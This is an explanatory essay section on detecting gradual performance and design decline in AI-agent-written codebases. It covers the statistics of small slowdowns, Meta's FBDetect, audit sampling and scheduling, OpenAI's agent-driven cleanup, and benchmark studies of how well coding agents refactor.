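Checks at merge time can't catch some kinds of decline. Churn and a fall in refactoring, such as the one GitClear reported, show up only over time, and a small slowdown can be lost in the noise of a single test. To catch and fix these problems, a team has to track measurements for weeks or months, audit the whole codebase periodically and schedule time for repairs.

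### How many runs a small slowdown takes

Suppose the timings of the online shop's speed test have a standard deviation of 2%, so that runs of the same version typically differ from their average by about that much. Averaging many runs reduces the noise. The average of n runs has a standard error, its typical distance from the true value, of 2%/√n. The team wants the difference between two averages, one from before a change and one from after, and both contain noise:

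standard error of the difference = 2% × √(2/n)

To be fairly sure that a slowdown is real, the team might require it to be at least three standard errors. Noise alone would produce an apparent slowdown that large only about once in 740 comparisons. For a 0.5% slowdown, solving 3 × 2% × √(2/n) = 0.5% gives n = 288, so the team needs 288 runs before the change and 288 after. Detecting a larger slowdown takes far fewer runs.

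| True slowdown | Runs of each version | Time per version, at 20 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 288 | 96 minutes |
| 1% | 72 | 24 minutes |
| 2% | 18 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 3 | 1 minute |

Even 288 runs will miss a real 0.5% slowdown about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Catching it nine times in ten takes about 590 runs of each version. Extra runs don't help if they are all distorted in the same way, such as when the server was busy on the day the team timed the new version. Alternating runs of the old and new versions on one machine removes much of this distortion.

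A gradual decline is therefore much easier to see in total than one change at a time. Ten changes that each slow the code by 0.5% together slow it by just over 5%, which a team can detect with three runs. The team then has to work out which changes caused the slowdown.

### Finding when a trend changed

A team can run the test a few times each night, or record timings from the live system, instead of timing every merge hundreds of times. It can then look for a lasting shift in the timings, which statisticians call change-point detection. One common method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of how far each measurement is from the average.

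Suppose the shop's speed test takes 20.0, 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.4, 20.5, 20.3 and 20.4 seconds on eight successive nights. The average is 20.2. The running total of the differences from it is −0.2, −0.3, −0.6, −0.8, −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and 0. This total falls while timings are below average and rises while they are above it, so the change most likely came after the fourth night, when the total is lowest. A statistical test then checks whether separate averages for the nights before and after that point fit the data much better than a single average.

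Meta was using this method on a large scale before coding agents became common. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitoring system that the company had by then run for seven years. The system tracks about 800,000 series of measurements, such as processor use and response times, from hundreds of services on millions of servers. It can detect a rise in processor use of 0.005 percentage points on Meta's main platform for PHP code. That platform has about 800 slowdowns a year, and roughly a tenth of them are smaller than 0.01 points. Even these small slowdowns would together have wasted about 4,000 servers.

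FBDetect's detection threshold follows the same square-root rule as the shop's speed test:

smallest detectable change ∝ √(variance ÷ number of samples)

Measurements of a whole service are so noisy that even Meta, which can collect an enormous number of samples, would need weeks to years to collect enough to detect a small increase in processor use. FBDetect reduces the noise by measuring individual functions. Servers regularly record which functions are running, and a function that appears in 8 of 100 snapshots accounts for about 8% of processor time. If a function normally uses 0.1% of the total, a rise of 0.005 percentage points is a 5% increase for that function, which is much easier to detect than the same rise across the whole service.

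False alarms are the harder problem. FBDetect's statistical test has a 1% significance level, so testing 800,000 series once would produce about 8,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Real data trigger more, because servers fail and traffic surges. In one month, FBDetect found 3.96 million sudden changes on the PHP platform alone. It discarded 99.7% of them because they soon went away. It then allowed for daily or weekly cycles, merged alarms that had the same cause, and removed cases where a developer had only moved work from one function to another.

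That left 217 reports, including a few gradual slowdowns. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of them, confirming 49 and rejecting 21. In 15 of the 21 false alarms, code had moved between functions and the filter had missed it. A team that refactors a lot will probably get more false alarms of this kind.

Yoon and colleagues also examined 61 real slowdowns for which FBDetect had not identified a cause. Of these, 28 had no clear culprit, usually because a new feature needed more processor time and many changes had each contributed. Better review of individual changes would probably not have prevented those 28.

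FBDetect can also miss gradual slowdowns. It looks for them by comparing the start of a period with the end, but the longest period in its published settings is 25 days. A slowdown that stays below the threshold in every 25-day period could continue undetected for years. A team therefore still needs to compare performance with a fixed version, for example through a cumulative budget.

Smaller teams can use the same approach with less precision. On a billing service with only 16 servers, FBDetect detects rises of 0.5 points by taking a snapshot of each server every second and comparing them with two weeks of history. Meta also tests code before release, and *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports finding slowdowns as small as 0.01% that way. For measures that a team calculates weekly, such as the share of duplicated lines, a simple chart marked with release dates may be enough.

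### What an audit examines

A chart can show that duplication has risen, but somebody has to look at the code to judge whether the design still makes sense. Few organisations do this regularly. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) cites a study in which only 26% of developers used tools to track technical debt and 7% of organisations monitored it systematically.

Auditors can't read a whole codebase closely, so they start with a sample. Suppose a codebase has 400 modules and the auditors have time for 30. If a tenth of all modules have a serious design problem, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the auditors find none, almost a tenth of the modules could still be affected. A random sample also allows a fair comparison with the previous audit. The auditors can add some of the most complex and most frequently changed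 files, where bad design does the most harm.

Auditors compare what each module does and depends on with the intended design. A reflexion model can list the unexpected dependencies. They should also reread the exceptions that ratchets have allowed to remain, and check whether the design document is out of date.

Searching for functions that do the same job is harder in an audit than at a merge, because the tool has to compare every function with every other. The shop's 8,000 functions make 32 million pairs, so even a false match rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 3,200 false matches. The auditors could read just the 50 closest matches, starting with code that handles money or permissions.

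To check security, the auditors list every route by which outside data can enter the system, the functions each route can reach, the permissions the system holds and the libraries it uses. They compare this list with the one from the last audit. In the shop example, the comparison would show that the customer export has become reachable from the internet. Permissions that nothing has used for months are good candidates for removal.

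The most direct test of maintainability is to time a standard future change. The team writes a few realistic requests, such as adding a second currency, along with tests that whoever does the work can't see. A developer or an agent carries out each request on a copy of the codebase. The team records the time, the cost and whether the tests pass, then discards the result.

If an agent does the work, the team should also run the same agent on last year's code. Otherwise, improvements in the AI model could mask a decline in the code. Like the paired experiments on inherited code, this comparison needs many attempts to detect small differences. If an agent's success rate fell from 50% to 44%, about the size of the loss in those experiments, the team would need about 550 attempts on each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. A fall from 80% to 50% would need only about 20. The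 test is therefore good at finding serious decay but will usually miss the early stages.

### How often to audit

As merges become more frequent, a fixed calendar allows more damage between audits. A simple model shows how the interval should change. Suppose an audit and the cleanup that follows take 40 hours of work, and each merged change leaves enough mess to slow every later change by 17 seconds. After k changes, the mess has cost about 17 × k²/2 seconds in total. Frequent cleanup costs too much in audits, and infrequent cleanup costs too much in slower work. The cheapest interval is

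k = √(2 × cost of audit and cleanup ÷ slowdown added per change)

which here is √(2 × 144,000 ÷ 17), or about 130 changes. At that point the mess has also cost the team about 40 hours, so the rule is to clean up when the accumulated loss equals the price of removing it. A team that merges ten changes a week would reach 130 in 13 weeks, and a team that merges 25 a week in about five.

If agents reduced the work of an audit and cleanup to ten hours, the best interval would halve to 65 changes. The interval should also be shorter if old mess is harder to remove because newer code depends on it. No team knows its equivalent of the 17 seconds precisely, but timing a standard change can give a rough figure.

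The model covers only damage that slows later development. An attacker could find an exposed customer list within a day, so the shop should update its list of entry points at every release. A sudden shift in a trend is also a reason to audit early.

### Cleanup at OpenAI and elsewhere

The best-known account of scheduled cleanup in agent-written code is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes an internal product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, including the tests. A team of three engineers, later seven, directed the work. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests, roughly 70 a week, and the codebase grew to around a million lines.

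Codex copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, and the code drifted. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", which according to Lopopolo "didn't scale". They then wrote a set of rules called golden principles, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and checking the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. Background agents now regularly search the code for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small refactoring pull requests. Lopopolo says people can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

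The numbers of pull requests and lines come from the project's records, and the Friday cleanups give a rough measure of how much time upkeep took. But Lopopolo doesn't compare duplication, defects or the time needed for a typical change before and after the new routine. The evidence that the routine works is the team's own judgement, and the team works for OpenAI, which sells Codex. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay over years.

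Detailed cleanup schedules from other companies are hard to find. The clearest independent case is HumanLayer's abandoned system, which went without cleanup. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, in which autonomous agents building a web browser made good early progress and then stalled because they couldn't extend their own code. Neither case shows that regular cleanup would have saved the project, but both support OpenAI's view that agents don't keep a codebase in order unless somebody arranges it.

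Meta has applied continuous cleanup to performance. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (2026), an AI agent now prepares fixes for slowdowns that FBDetect has found, and people review them. This is easier than restructuring code because the agent starts with a specific fault and the team can measure whether the fix worked.

### Choosing what to clean up

Agents are much better at carrying out a refactoring than at deciding which one a codebase needs. Thillen and colleagues collected 100 large refactorings that developers had made in 87 open-source projects. Each refactoring changed 92 files on average. An agent scored zero if it broke the tests. Otherwise, its score was the share of the intended code-pattern changes it made.

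GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% when given a detailed description of the refactoring, but only 7.9% when told just which area needed attention. Asking it to write a plan first raised the score to 15.1%, and letting a judge with access to the answer choose among several plans raised it to 20.6%. In some cases, agents fixated on an obvious detail, such as a typo in a class name. In others, they added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of imports.

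The scores are low partly because the scoring rewards only the developers' own choice, when other refactorings might have been just as good. The gap is still large enough to matter in practice. A team will probably get better results by ending its audit with specific instructions than by asking an agent to tidy the pricing module.

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 14,998 commits by agents to Java code in real projects. Of these, 26% both mentioned refactoring and contained some. Removing duplication was the main purpose of only 1.1% of these refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% of human refactoring. The human figure comes from earlier research at Microsoft, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But if agents create more duplicates and few people ask agents to remove them, the copies will accumulate.

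### Renaming or restructuring

Horikawa and colleagues found that small edits confined to the inside of a function, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of agents' refactorings, only slightly more than the 24.4% for people. The largest category for both was "high-level" refactoring, but this includes renaming a function, so we can infer little about architecture from it. The typical refactoring commit left the number of design faults unchanged. The most useful changes altered both a function's interface and its contents, and typically shortened the class by about 15 lines.

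Agents restructure code more when they are given a tool's report of what is wrong with it. Hagatulah and colleagues had an agent refactor 24,620 short contest programs twice, once using only its own judgement and once with CodeScene's reports on faults such as deep nesting. A refactoring counted as effective if the program's CodeHealth score rose and it still passed its tests, which the agent couldn't see.

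| Language | Passed tests, no reports | Passed tests, with reports | Effective, no reports | Effective, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

In Java, the share of the agent's refactoring operations that moved part of a function into a new function rose from 6% to 45%. But the agent often connected the pieces badly, and the number of Java functions with too many parameters rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

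On the worst files, those with CodeHealth scores below a threshold of 4.9 to 7.1 depending on the language, the agent was less likely to succeed with the reports than without them, because it attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. A cleanup schedule would normally put these files first. A team should therefore write tests for them before asking an agent to restructure them.

The agent used a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and stronger models may cope better with bad files. The same score was used to guide the agent and to judge it, and one author works for CodeScene. The study is good evidence that feedback changes what an agent attempts, but weaker evidence that the code became easier to maintain.

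### Whether the program still works

Stronger models often preserve behaviour when they refactor code but leave the refactoring incomplete. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks in large open-source projects. An agent succeeds if it passes the tests and meets every essential requirement on an expert-written list for the task. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 54.8% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 46.7% and GPT-5.5 on 44.8%, each plus or minus about seven points. In a common test setup, most models passed the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks, so incomplete work accounted for many of the failures. Agents often moved shared code into a new module without deleting the original, so a refactoring meant to remove duplication added another copy.

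*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger jobs. Agents had 6 to 30 hours to move an entire project to a different technology, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust, without changing the project's behavior. The benchmark checked each result in three stages.

| Stage | Runs remaining |
|---|---|
| All runs | 520 |
| The agent really replaced the old technology | 340 |
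| The new version also passed every fixed test | 88 |
| Six other agents found no difference in behaviour | 28 |

The last stage is the most relevant to ordinary cleanup. The projects averaged about 6,500 fixed checks each, yet other agents found changed behavior in 60 of the 88 versions that passed them all. If a team merges cleanup changes after a one-minute review and a test run, some of those changes will probably alter the program in ways nobody notices. Teams can use the researchers' method, because a refactoring always has the old version as a reference. An agent can run both versions on many inputs and look for any difference.

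Tests also can't show that a refactoring happened, since the untouched code passes them all. In 30 runs, agents didn't do the migration, so the behaviour stayed intact. A cleanup task needs a separate measure of success, such as how many of the targeted duplicate functions were removed.

Only 28 runs, or 5.4%, succeeded, but this understates what agents can do in routine cleanup, which is far smaller and doesn't require thousands of perfect results. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, scored 47 out of 100. Agents are also improving quickly. On 30 of Scale AI's tasks, the success rate rose from under 20% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% with Opus 4.7 eight months later. Both benchmarks predate the current flagship models, which may do better.

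### Whether repeated passes settle down

A scheduled cleanup runs repeatedly on much of the same code. If an agent always finds something to change, it will create work for reviewers and new chances to break things. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 short, already well-structured pieces of Java code more readable, five times in a row.

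The model left 45% of lines unchanged on the first pass, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% on the next four. It mostly settled down, even when the researchers started with meaningless names or no comments, but it never stopped making changes completely. When asked to focus on naming, it sometimes changed names back and forth. The average piece of code grew from fewer than 60 lines to about 73, not counting comments and blank lines, and the number of functions roughly doubled. Each pass also broke a few programs.

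If a whole codebase behaved like these short pieces, the fifth pass over the shop's 200,000 lines would still affect about 16,000 of them, with little benefit. An open-ended request to improve the code is therefore a poor recurring task. An agent that looks for violations of written rules, as OpenAI's background agents do, can stop when it finds none.
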